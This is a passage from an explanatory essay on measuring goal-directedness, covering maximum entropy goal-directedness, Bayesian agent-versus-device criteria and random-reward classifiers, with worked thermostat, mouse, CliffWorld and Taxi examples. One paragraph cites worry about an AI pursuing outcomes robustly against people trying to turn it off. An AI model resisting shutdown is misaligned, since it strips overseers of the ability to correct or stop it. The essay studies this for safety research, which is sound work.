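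Suppose the cheese is two steps away, and the mouse gets it only if both steps go the right way. Cheese is worth 1 and anything else 0. Let β be ln 9, about 2.2, so that cheese has a weight of 9 and any other outcome a weight of 1. If the first step was right, the forecaster gives the right second step a 9 in 10 chance, or 90%. If the first step was wrong, both outcomes have a weight of 1, so the forecaster gives each second step a 50% chance. The weight of each first step is the sum of the weights of the outcomes that can follow it. That is 10 for the right step and 2 for the wrong one, so the right step has an 83% chance. Overall, the forecaster gives the mouse a 75% chance of getting the cheese.

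Gleave and Toyer prove a simpler rule that gives the same result. In an environment without chance, the probability of each complete path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The four paths here have weights of 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the path to the cheese has a probability of 9/12.

The last step is to find the best β. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the forecaster's average score, as β changes, is the observed policy's expected utility minus the forecasting policy's. The algorithm therefore raises β when the observed policy earns more than the forecasting policy and lowers it when the observed policy earns less. For the mouse that earns 0.6 in a single choice, the search can start at β = 0, where the forecasting policy earns zero. The slope there is 0.6, so a full step takes β to 0.6. The forecasting policy then earns 0.54, and the next steps take β to 0.66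 and 0.68, approaching 0.69. The score has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For a perfect policy the best β is infinite, so the algorithm never reaches it, but the score still converges.

The analyst doesn't need to know how the environment works for this, but she must be able to run other policies in it. A log of past behaviour isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much utility the forecasting policies would achieve.

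A forecaster may have only a log of the observed policy's own choices. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating MEG by averaging over the log. They call this estimate unbiased, which is true if the forecaster fixes β in advance. If she picks the best β after seeing the log, the score will be too high when the log is short. For example, if a mouse that chooses by coin toss makes only one choice, a β of either plus or minus infinity predicts that choice perfectly, so the mouse scores 0.69 although its true MEG is zero. Over a hundred choices, the average excess falls to about 0.005 per choice.

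### When the goal is unknown

Often the analyst has no particular goal in mind. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some direction nobody has identified. For such cases they define MEG over a utility class, the set of utility functions the analyst allows as candidates. The score is the highest MEG of any function in the class.

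The analyst can also name only the target variables, which are what the goal is supposed to be about, and allow every utility function over them. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three utility functions need considering, because rescaling makes no difference. The mouse may prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or not care. Most targets allow far more, and the choice of which class of utility functions to allow can change the score considerably.

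One theorem compares scores for targets at different points in a causal chain. If the mouse's actions affect whether it gets the cheese only through where it ends up, then its score for its final position is at least as high as its score for cheese. The proof assigns each position the expected utility of the outcomes that could follow from it, so every policy earns the same expected utility as before. An analyst who suspects a distant goal may therefore find evidence for it much earlier in the chain. But if the mouse's noises also helped it get the cheese, its position alone might not be enough.

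To search a large class of utility functions, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust its parameters along with β. Using a rule similar to the one for β, they raise the utility of states that the observed policy visits more often than the forecasting policy does, and lower the utility of states it visits less often. But with a neural network the score can have many peaks, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest, which gives only a lower bound on the true score.

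### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between these corners, so the agent has to go around it. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. Each step in the goal square earns 10 points, each step on the cliff loses 10, and each step anywhere else loses 1.

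Known-utility MEG was computed from the environment's actual rewards, and unknown-utility MEG with a small neural network that could assign any utility to each state. Because the network's result depends on its random starting point, several runs were averaged.

In one experiment they extended the goal from one square to two, three and four squares along the top row and the last column, and scored an optimal policy for each version:

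| Squares in the goal | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All of these policies are optimal, but the known-utility score falls by more than half between the first row and the third. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a deliberate aim. For example, an agent inside a larger goal can move between its squares without losing points, so the forecaster can't predict which way it will move. The score then rises slightly from three squares to four, and the paper doesn't explain why.

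The unknown-utility score hardly changes. MacDermott and colleagues mapped where the agents spent their time and found that, even with four goal squares, the optimal policy kept heading for the same few nearby ones. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behaviour better than the true utility function does, and few policies do well on it.

In the first row, the unknown-utility score of 34.3 is the lower of the two. The highest possible score should be at least about 37.8, because a network of this kind can closely approximate the real rewards. The search probably stopped too early or at a local maximum, so 34.3 is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

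These totals also depend on the length of the task. With four possible moves, each decision adds at most 1.39, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions. MacDermott and colleagues adapted their algorithm from imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations. The sample program in imitation's *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* uses a narrower CliffWorld and stops after eight steps. With four moves per step, no policy there could score above 11.1.

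### A steep fall

The other experiment added random moves. An ε-greedy policy takes the best action except that, with probability ε, it picks one at random.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
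| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, which MacDermott and colleagues expected. The 2.4 in the first row is surprisingly low, because that policy takes the best action at least 90% of the time and the optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. The table has no row for an ε of zero, so the two experiments may not be exactly comparable, but the gap is very large.

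Randomness alone can't account for it. With four possible moves, a forecaster who knew the 10% policy exactly would still improve on guessing by about three quarters as much as she would for a policy without random moves. The unknown-utility score of 26.1 roughly matches this. So some utility function predicts the policy well, but the one its designers built it to maximise does not.

A possible cause, which the paper doesn't test, is that a soft-optimal policy often makes mistakes that lose little reward but rarely makes ones that lose a lot. An ε-greedy policy makes both equally often, so it is as likely to step off a cliff by accident as to take a harmless detour.

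Suppose an agent makes two choices, each between a right and a wrong action. A mistake loses 1 point in the first choice and 20 points in the second. With ε at 0.1, the agent gets each choice wrong 5% of the time. If the forecaster assumes a large β, the agent's occasional 20-point mistakes give her a very low score. Her best β is about 0.17, which predicts a 3% chance of the 20-point mistake but a 46% chance of the 1-point mistake, so her forecast for the first choice is barely better than a coin flip. The agent's MEG is 0.56, compared with 1.39 for an agent that makes no mistakes. A forecaster who knew the 5% error rate would score 0.99.

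If she can also choose the utility function, she can pretend that both mistakes are equally bad. A soft-optimal policy then gets each choice wrong 5% of the time, and she scores the full 0.99. The neural network in CliffWorld may have found a similar utility function. If so, its high score comes partly from fitting the agent's mistakes, and the function needn't be the agent's goal.

This mismatch may not be the whole explanation, since the score falls by 60% in the two-choice example and by 94% in CliffWorld. Known-utility MEG depends only on expected utility, so a score of 2.4 implies that a policy not much more predictable than random guessing could earn as many points as the 10% policy. That would be possible if random moves beside a windy cliff lost many points, but MacDermott and colleagues don't report how many points each policy earned.

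Other agents' mistakes may follow neither pattern. In the grid-world experiments of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the share of the agent's actions that were optimal fell roughly linearly with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. An ε-greedy agent would have made mistakes equally often at every distance. If an agent like the one in the experiments had a low known-utility score, it could have made a few mistakes that each lost a lot of utility or many that each lost a little, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone.

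## How do Bayesian criteria decide between an agent and a device?

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, so it can give a high score to behaviour that a simple rule would predict just as well, such as the feeding of Bennett's sea creature. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the goal with a rule instead. Its criterion uses a record of a system's inputs and outputs to calculate the probability that the system is an "agent", described by what it optimises, rather than a "device", described by how it responds to each input.

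They illustrate the idea with three examples from Dennett. Newtonian physics explains why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. Part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well by reacting to the current position without searching ahead. Described as an input-output rule, it is an enormous list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a short description. The thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

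### How the criterion works

Bayes' rule requires the probability of the record under each hypothesis. An agent could have many goals and a device could follow many rules, so each hypothesis is a mixture, a weighted average over those goals or rules.

In the experiments, a device's rule depends only on the context, which is what the device senses now and what it did last. A forecaster who assumes a device doesn't know the rule, so she learns it from the record, one context at a time. With two possible actions, she gives each a 1/2 chance when a context first comes up. If the system keeps choosing the same action there, she raises that action's probability to 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. The product of the first n of these forecasts is 1/(n + 1). The general formula is

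P(record | device) = Π over contexts c of [ (A − 1)! × Π n(c, i)! / (n(c) + A − 1)! ]

Here A is the number of actions, n(c) is the number of times context c came up, and n(c, i) is the number of times the system chose action i in that context. The inner product runs over the actions. The formula averages over every possible set of action probabilities in each context, giving each set equal weight.

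A forecaster who assumes an agent first works out the best actions for each candidate goal. She assumes that the agent is ε-greedy, which here means that it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the other actions with probability ε. She doesn't know ε, so she averages over all values from 0 to 1. For one goal, this gives

P(record | goal) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, K) × Π 1/b × Π 1/(A − b)

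T is the number of steps, K is the number of those steps on which the system took a best action, and C(T, K) is the number of ways to choose K steps out of T. b is the number of equally good best actions at each step. The first product covers the K steps with a best action, and the second covers the rest. If there is always a single best action and the system always takes it, the result is 1/(T + 1). The forecaster then averages over the N goals, weighting them equally.

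Orseau and colleagues give the two hypotheses equal prior probability, so the probability of an agent is

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [ P(record | agent) + P(record | device) ]

Unlike MEG, this criterion counts mistakes without asking how much they cost, so it suits agents like the ε-greedy ones in CliffWorld better.

### Six journeys on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the criterion on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which are the candidate goals. A device's context is its last move and what is in the square ahead, which may be a wall, empty space or a balloon of a particular colour. There are 24 contexts, so there are about 280 trillion rules that assign one move to each context.

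Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the record's probability, so lower is better. Scoring 1 lower multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The last column gives the resulting odds.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device, over 100 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent, about 900 to 1 |
| Detour to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent, about 100,000 to 1 |
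| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device, over 100 billion to 1 |
| Switching balloons | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, about 12 to 1 |

The circling system made 25 moves. If its circle was a loop of four squares, it turned at every step and met four contexts, three of them six times and one seven times. With four possible actions, six consistent choices have a probability of 1/84 and seven have a probability of 1/120. Multiplying these probabilities across the four contexts gives a score of 18.08, close to the paper's 18.01. Going in circles doesn't bring the triangle to any balloon, so the agent forecaster does slightly worse than random guessing, which would score 34.7.

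A system doesn't have to be efficient to be classified as an agent. One system took a detour and needed 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, but the agent hypothesis was still much more probable than the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon made up for the poor route.

The result for the system that switched balloons depends on whether the analyst allows an agent to change goals. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before getting there. With a single fixed goal, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1 and lost to the device hypothesis by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the score fell to 30.3. Each change of goal carries a penalty, about 5.3 at step 50 with four goals, so the agent hypothesis would soon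 lose if the system changed goals every few steps.

For the random moves, Orseau and colleagues report a 92% probability of a device. Guessing all 100 moves at random would score 138.6, better than either hypothesis. The Bayesian criterion has no option for "neither", so the 92% means only that the device hypothesis did less badly than the agent hypothesis. MEG, by contrast, would give a truly random policy a score of zero.

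### Pushing the wall-follower

A disturbance test needs a system that can respond, and the grid experiments may not have had one. The simulator let the experimenter steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, so there needn't have been a policy behind them. But for the wall-follower, Orseau and colleagues also print a rule that would produce such behaviour. It keeps going in the same direction until there is a wall in front of it, then turns left. (Their text says right, but their table of moves says left.)

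They remark that an observer might be tempted to say that this system "wants to avoid walls" until she learns the rule. But neither avoiding walls nor staying close to them was among the candidate goals, so the agent score of 45.6 shows only that the system wasn't heading for a balloon.

A disturbance test can check the wall hypothesis directly. Suppose the system is walking along the edge of an empty rectangular room, and the experimenter moves it two squares towards the middle. The square ahead is still empty, so the system keeps walking straight, two squares from the wall. It does nothing to cancel the push, so the variance ratio for its distance from that wall is 1 on this stretch.

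At the end of the room the wall-follower meets another wall, turns left and is next to a wall again. It takes just as long to meet that wall after a push of one square as after a push of five, which counts against calling this recovery, although it could look like recovery over a long run. The wall-follower doesn't control its direction either. If the experimenter forces it to take one step sideways, it keeps going that way because that step is now its last move. The two methods therefore give broadly the same result for the wall-follower, although neither has ruled out every possible goal.

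### The thermostat and the list of goals

The thermostat is a harder case because it clearly controls the room's temperature, yet Orseau and colleagues consider it borderline. They don't calculate a probability for it, but one is easy to calculate with their formulas.

Suppose we record a thermostat for 20 steps. The room is too cold at ten steps and warm enough at the other ten, and the thermostat makes no mistakes. There are two contexts, "cold" and "warm", and two actions, "on" and "off". The device forecaster has to learn the response to each context from ten examples, so it gives the record a probability of 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121.

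The agent forecaster has a list of N goals. One of them, keeping the room near the set temperature, correctly predicts all 20 actions, so the record has a probability of 1/21 under that goal. Suppose each of the others, such as making the room as hot as possible, predicts only half of them correctly. The record is then 184,756 times less probable under each of those goals, which is negligible, so the average over the list is about 1/(21N).

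With two goals on the list, the probability of an agent is (1/42) / (1/42 + 1/121), or 0.74. With ten goals it is 0.37. The thermostat and its behaviour are the same in both cases, but its classification changes from probable agent to probable device because the analyst listed eight more goals that it doesn't have. The classification changes when the list grows from five goals to six.

A longer record helps the agent hypothesis. The table also gives the result for 200 error-free steps, half of them cold and half warm:

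| Candidate goals | Agent probability, 20 steps | Agent probability, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

The agent forecaster has an advantage because she has to learn only how often the thermostat takes the best action, while the device forecaster has to learn two responses. The device forecaster's penalty for each extra response grows as the record gets longer. The agent forecaster's advantage doesn't mean the thermostat has shown any greater ability to keep the room warm.

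The choice of contexts matters for the same reason. Suppose the device's context also includes whether the light is on, which makes no difference to the thermostat. If each of the four resulting contexts comes up five times in the 20 steps, the probability that a device would produce the observed actions falls to 1/1,296. With ten goals, the probability that the thermostat is an agent then rises from 0.37 to 0.86. An analyst can therefore make the thermostat look like a device by adding irrelevant goals, or like an agent by adding irrelevant sensors.

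MEG counts only the best-scoring goal, so adding a goal to the list can raise the score but never lower it. The Bayesian criterion averages over the list, so each goal that predicts badly lowers the average. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that no refinement of the definition of agency would remove its dependence on the observer's prior commitments. Orseau and colleagues accept this about their own measure, which they call relative and subjective.

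A disturbance test doesn't involve this list. The experimenter still has to choose a variable, but once she has chosen the room's temperature, the number of other variables she considered makes no difference.

Adding a disturbance to the record doesn't settle whether the thermostat is an agent either. Suppose someone opens a window during the 20 steps, so the room is cold at 15 and warm at 5, and the thermostat still makes no mistakes. The device probability rises to 1/16 × 1/6 = 1/96. With ten goals, the probability of an agent falls from 0.37 to 0.31, even though the thermostat resisted a disturbance.

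Both the agent description and the device description predict that the system will resist disturbances. "Heat when it's cold" is an input-output rule, but in a room that loses heat, following it also controls the temperature. A high probability of a device therefore means that the analyst didn't need a goal to predict the system's actions, though the system may still have a controlled variable.

Disturbances can separate the two descriptions when the rule and the goal predict different actions. The goal description led by only 6.85 for the system that went straight to a balloon, because a simple rule could produce much of the same path. If an experimenter kept moving the system to new places and it kept taking the shortest route to the balloon, a rule based on the square ahead would fail repeatedly, while the goal description would keep predicting correctly. Bennett required this kind of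 variety before attributing a goal.

### Every rule and every goal

Orseau and colleagues also describe a version of the criterion that doesn't need a short list of rules or goals. It includes every rule that a computer program can express and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, which is a form of Solomonoff's prior. It can weight reward functions in the same way, so simple goals start with more weight than complicated ones.

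This creates a problem because one of the programs is an interpreter for agents, which takes a goal and outputs the best action. Every agent is therefore also a device, and its program is only as long as the description of its goal plus the interpreter. If the interpreter adds ten bits, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about 1,000 to 1, no matter how long the record is or how impressive the behaviour.

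One remedy is a speed prior, which also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Planning ahead usually takes a lot of computation, so a device that imitates an agent receives a large penalty. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for the computation its planning requires, so if every device can also be represented as an agent, everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising complex goals too, for instance by giving a goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−2ℓ. This reduces the weight of a 20-bit goal from about one in a million to about one in a trillion. They offer this penalty only as an example, and their argument doesn't single it out as the right one.

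The worry that every device can be represented as an agent is well founded. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some combination of a goal and an environment. They treat the environment as part of what the system "believes", so it doesn't have to match the real one. In one construction that works for any deterministic policy, the system is said to believe that it will permanently lose all chance of success the first time it departs from that policy. The timer heater, for example, might be said to believe that it can never succeed unless it runs from six to nine every morning.

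McGregor and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge to approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. If any deterministic behaviour can be optimal, optimal behaviour has no special features for an observer to look for. The grid experiments avoid this problem because Orseau and colleagues fixed both the grid and the four goals, and going in circles is optimal for none of them. The result therefore depends on ruling out contrived goals in advance. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such goals will rarely if ever help to explain a real system, although their framework cannot rank one interpretation above another.

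*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a way to check, without comparing predictions, whether a system can be interpreted as solving a POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the system can't see the full state of the world. Using a model of how the system's internal state changes, an analyst checks whether that internal state could represent beliefs about the hidden state of the world, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs. The analyst therefore needs to know about the system's workings as well as its behaviour.

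Another approach measures how much shorter a goal's description is than a program that achieves the goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes one such definition, by Vanessa Kosoy. For a given utility function, an analyst finds the shortest program that would earn at least as much utility as the system does, then subtracts the length of the utility function's description. The score is the largest difference for any utility function. A system like AlphaGo should score highly, because winning at Go is easy to describe but seems to need a long program, while a thermostat should score close to zero. Nobody could calculate the score in practice, because doing so requires a search over all utility functions.

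### Comparing random goals with random actions

Xu and Rivera's own measure is meant to be easier to compute. It replaces the list of goals with randomly generated reward functions and tests whether a policy looks more like the result of optimising one of these functions or like a random choice of actions. They acknowledge that random policies are only a rough substitute for the device mixture of Orseau and colleagues, whose definition they call more elegant.

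They generate policies in three ways. In uniform policy sampling, they choose a random action for every state. In uniform reward sampling, they give every state or transition a random reward, then find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for those rewards. In uniform sparsity sampling, they do the same but put rewards on only some states or transitions and leave the rest at or near zero. They use sparse rewards to represent simple goals, and they expect the resulting policies to be more far-sighted because the reward may be many steps away.

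The score G is the ratio of the policy's probability under one method to its probability under another. In the basic version,

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. There are four deterministic policies, each with a probability of 1/4 if we choose actions at random. Suppose we instead pick a random reward for each room, which the mouse gets for every step it spends there. The best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay. Half the time that room is A, so the policy "stay in A, leave B" has a probability of 1/2. That is twice its probability under random actions, so it scores 2. So does the opposite policy, "stay in B, leave A". Always staying put and always moving are optimal only in a tie, so they score zero.

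In this small example, G agrees with a disturbance test. If we move the mouse that prefers A into room B, it goes back, while a mouse that always stays put would remain there. They agree because G depends on the whole policy, including what the mouse would do in a room it wouldn't normally enter. This kind of resistance partly motivated the measure. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, a forerunner of the paper, raises concerns about an AI that steers the world towards some outcome in a way that is "robust to perturbations", such as people trying to turn it off. But neither work tests policies by disturbing the environment while they run.

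With more than a few states, there are too many policies and reward functions to calculate G directly. Xu and Rivera therefore generate equal numbers of policies by two methods and train a classifier to tell which method produced each. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from random rewards, Bayes' rule gives G = p / (1 − p). G is 1 when p is 0.5, and 4 when p is 0.8.

Xu and Rivera first tried this on 10,000 small Markov decision processes, each with ten states and four actions. Every action had a fixed result, and in every state at least one action left the system where it was. They found optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards in half of the processes and assigned random policies to the other half. The most useful feature for the classifier was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that resembled reward-seeking ones did this less often and passed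 through states that led to more other states. Xu and Rivera link this to earlier work in which optimal policies tended to keep more options available.

The method worked less well in other processes. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 reward functions for processes in which each action could lead to any state, with random probabilities, and found that almost every function had a different optimal policy. The most common policy came up only one to three times. Optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so a classifier had little to distinguish them by. Their classifiers also couldn't reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards spread over every state.

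### Taxis and language models

A harder test used Taxi, a standard simulated task in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drop her off at the right place. The task has 500 states and six actions. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, then trained classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers did this well, but it was less clear what they had learned.

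Xu and Rivera expected policies trained on Taxi's normal reward to resemble the sparse group, because most of that reward comes from a single successful drop-off. The classifiers put them firmly in the dense group, possibly because the taxi can earn its drop-off reward only once, whereas a policy trained on random rewards can loop and collect the same reward repeatedly. Policies that planned ahead with a search algorithm should have looked more goal-directed than the policies they started from, but the classifiers rated them similarly.

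In another test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi would get stuck in loops. The ratings stayed about the same, which they treat as a failure. They suggest that the classifiers may have been measuring how often a policy stays put. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, an earlier account of experiments on Taxi, reported that the ratings matched the researchers' intuitions, including for policies scrambled in this way. The classifiers in that account used a somewhat different sparse reward, limited to states that end the task, and less-trained policies.

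A taxi stuck in a loop can't deliver its passenger even if nobody interferes, let alone recover from being pushed off course. If its policy gets the same rating as a working one, a high rating is not evidence that a policy can recover from disturbances. Xu and Rivera call the Taxi results inconclusive and caution against giving much weight to any of these tests, because there is no agreed way to know which policies are goal-directed.

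Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. They trained copies of it further on school mathematics problems, some on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on only one random token in each text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, and applied it to copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems. The classifier rated the copies trained on one token as the most sparse, those trained on ten tokens as less sparse, and those trained on every token as the least sparse.

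This shows that the amount of feedback in training leaves a trace that carries over from one set of problems to another. But in both cases the model was learning to predict text, and learning from fewer tokens doesn't obviously give it a simpler or more distant goal. Xu and Rivera describe the two kinds of training as only analogous to sparse and dense rewards. They add that the classifier may have learned to recognise side effects of the training procedure, and that they haven't shown it works on other models.

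## How does the choice of utility class change the result?

If a utility function can depend on a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible MEG score. The analyst can write a utility function that gives one point whenever the system does what the policy prescribes and nothing otherwise, which makes that policy the only optimal one. The timer heater, for example, would perfectly achieve the "goal" of being on from six to nine and off for the rest of the day.

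The utility function usually has to depend on what the system observes as well as what it does. Suppose a thermostat keeps its heater on half the time. If the only target variable is whether the heater is on, the thermostat scores zero, because a preference for "on" or "off" doesn't help predict when it will switch. If the analyst adds the sensed temperature as a target variable, the thermostat scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

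A random policy scores below the maximum, but it also gets the best score its randomness allows. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any policy that gives every action some chance has the soft-optimal form for some set of action values, and some reward function produces those values. A forecaster that can choose any reward function can therefore match the policy exactly, so MEG measures only how predictable the policy is. The lopsided mouse, which finds cheese more reliably on the left than on the right, would then score 0.36 instead of 0.19.

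MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and say there is therefore little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. They propose leaving the system's actions out of the target variables and defining utility over the effects of those actions. They also mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. Under either approach, the analyst still has to decide which functions to allow or how much to penalise them.

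### A room with three actions

Suppose a room starts either one degree too cold (−1) or one degree too warm (+1), with equal chance. A device senses the temperature and then changes it by −1, 0 or +1. The target variable is the final temperature:

| Start | Device adds −1 | Device adds 0 | Device adds +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| +1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A thermostat adds 1 when the room is cold and subtracts 1 when it is warm, so the room ends at 0. A stuck heater always adds 1, so the room ends at 0 or 2. A dead heater always adds 0, so the room stays where it started.

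The starting temperature acts as the disturbance. With no device, the final temperature would have a variance of 1. The thermostat reduces this to 0, so its variance ratio is 0. The stuck heater makes the room warmer on average, but the final temperatures are still one degree either side of their mean, so the variance and the ratio are both 1. The dead heater's ratio is also 1.

The most that any device can score here is ln 3, or about 1.10.

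Suppose the analyst allows only linear utility functions, so the goal must be to make the room as hot as possible or as cold as possible. An extra degree is worth the same from either start, so the forecaster gives an action a the weight exp(β × a) whether the room is cold or warm. The thermostat adds 1 half the time and subtracts 1 half the time, so her average score is

½ × β + ½ × (−β) − ln(e^β + 1 + e^−β) = −ln(e^β + 1 + e^−β)

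This is highest when β is 0, where it equals −ln 3, the score from random guessing, so the thermostat's MEG is 0. For the stuck heater, the forecaster can raise β until she is almost certain of "+1", so her average approaches 0 and the MEG is 0 − (−ln 3) = 1.10. MEG therefore gives the lowest possible score to the device that controls the temperature perfectly and the highest to one that doesn't control it at all.

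The result reverses if utility is minus the squared distance from 0, a kind of penalty that control engineers often use. From either start, the three possible final temperatures have utilities of 0, −1 and −4. The thermostat is the only policy that always achieves a utility of 0, so it scores 1.10.

The stuck heater gets 0 from a cold start and −4 from a warm one, an average of −2. Random actions would average −1.67, so it does slightly worse than chance, and the best β is slightly negative, at about −0.11. The weights of the three outcomes are then 1, 1.12 and 1.56, which gives them probabilities of 0.272, 0.304 and 0.424. The stuck heater produces the outcomes worth 0 and −4 equally often, so the forecaster averages

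½ × ln 0.272 + ½ × ln 0.424 = −1.08

Random guessing averages −1.10, and the difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.02. This is very weak evidence that the heater is avoiding 0. MacDermott and colleagues mention that MEG could be made negative whenever a policy does worse than chance, which would make this score −0.02.

If the analyst doesn't know the reference value, she can allow squared distance from any temperature. The stuck heater is then the only optimal policy for a reference value of 2, because the closest reachable temperature to 2 from a cold start is 0, and from a warm start the heater reaches 2 exactly. It scores 1.10, the same as the thermostat with a reference value of 0.

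If she allows every function of the final temperature, even the dead heater scores 1.10, because one such function gives one point for −1 or +1 and zero for any other temperature.

| | Thermostat | Stuck heater | Dead heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MEG, linear utilities | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |
| MEG, squared distance from 0 | 1.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| MEG, squared distance from any reference value | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
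| MEG, any function of final temperature | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

All nine deterministic policies get the maximum score in the last row. The only final temperature the device can reach from both starts is 0, so the analyst can choose a favourite temperature for each start almost independently. Leaving the actions out of the target variables makes no difference, because the start and the final temperature together determine the action.

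The remedy works better when the starts are more varied. Suppose the room can also start at 0. The dead heater leaves the room at −1 when it could have moved the room to 0, and at 0 when it could have moved the room to −1. No function of the final temperature can be both higher at −1 than at 0 and higher at 0 than at −1, so the dead heater's score falls to 0.30. Of the 27 deterministic policies, 16 still get the maximum score, including the thermostat and the stuck heater.

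### Which devices each class favours

A utility class without reference values underrates regulators, which are systems that keep a variable at an intermediate value. Curved utility functions help only a little if they always rise or always fall with temperature. The best of them gives the thermostat 0.55, half the maximum, by treating it as important to avoid cold but unimportant how warm the room gets. This bias could easily arise in practice because researchers often use reward functions that are weighted sums of features. If temperature is the only feature, they will miss the thermostat. Adding squared temperature as a second feature solves this, because a weighted sum of the two can peak at any temperature.

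Classes with free reference values have the opposite bias and give high scores to stuck devices. In the three-action room, this is hard to call a mistake, because a working thermostat set to 2 would also add 1 from both starts. It has the same policy as the stuck heater, so no score based on the policy alone could distinguish them.

An analyst could distinguish the thermostat set to 2 from the stuck heater by starting the room at 3, where the thermostat would lower the temperature by a degree and the heater would raise it by one. But a reference value of 4 would then explain the stuck heater's behaviour, and however hot she makes the room, a higher reference value will fit.

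She could instead allow only reference values that the device can reach from every starting state. In the original room, only 0 qualifies, and the stuck heater scores 0.02. The same rule would give a low score to a working thermostat set to 2 if its heater was too weak to reach 2 from a cold start.

### Charging for complexity

A complexity penalty lowers the score for each piece of information needed to write down the utility function. Picking out one of the nine policies in the original room requires specifying one of three actions for each start, so the penalty is ln 9 = 2.20 in the units of the score. A perfect prediction gains 1.10 per decision. A utility function built to fit one policy therefore makes up for its penalty after two decisions, and after twenty it has gained 22 against a penalty of 2.20.

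A list of what the system does in every situation generally improves the fit enough to offset the penalty once the system has made about as many decisions as there are situations. The penalty is therefore effective in a large environment where situations rarely recur and weak in a small one that the system goes through many times.

It also doesn't solve the stuck heater case, because "hotter is better" is one of the simplest utility functions. The thermostat's function is probably more complex, since it has to include a reference value.

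### Missing variables

A system with a real goal can get a low score if the analyst tests the wrong variable. Suppose the three-action device heats or cools a kitchen and a bedroom by the same amount. Each room independently starts at −1 or +1. The device senses both rooms but responds only to the kitchen, which it always brings to 0. It scores 1.10 for the kitchen's temperature but 0.02 for the bedroom's, if the analyst allows squared distance from any reference value for the bedroom.

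Allowing every utility function of the bedroom's temperature raises the score to 0.41, but the function that produces this score assigns higher utility to −2, 0 and 2 than to −1 and 1. It fits because the device never adds 0, which has nothing to do with the kitchen. The variance ratio is 0 for the kitchen and 2 for the bedroom, so a disturbance test of the bedroom would also fail to detect the goal.

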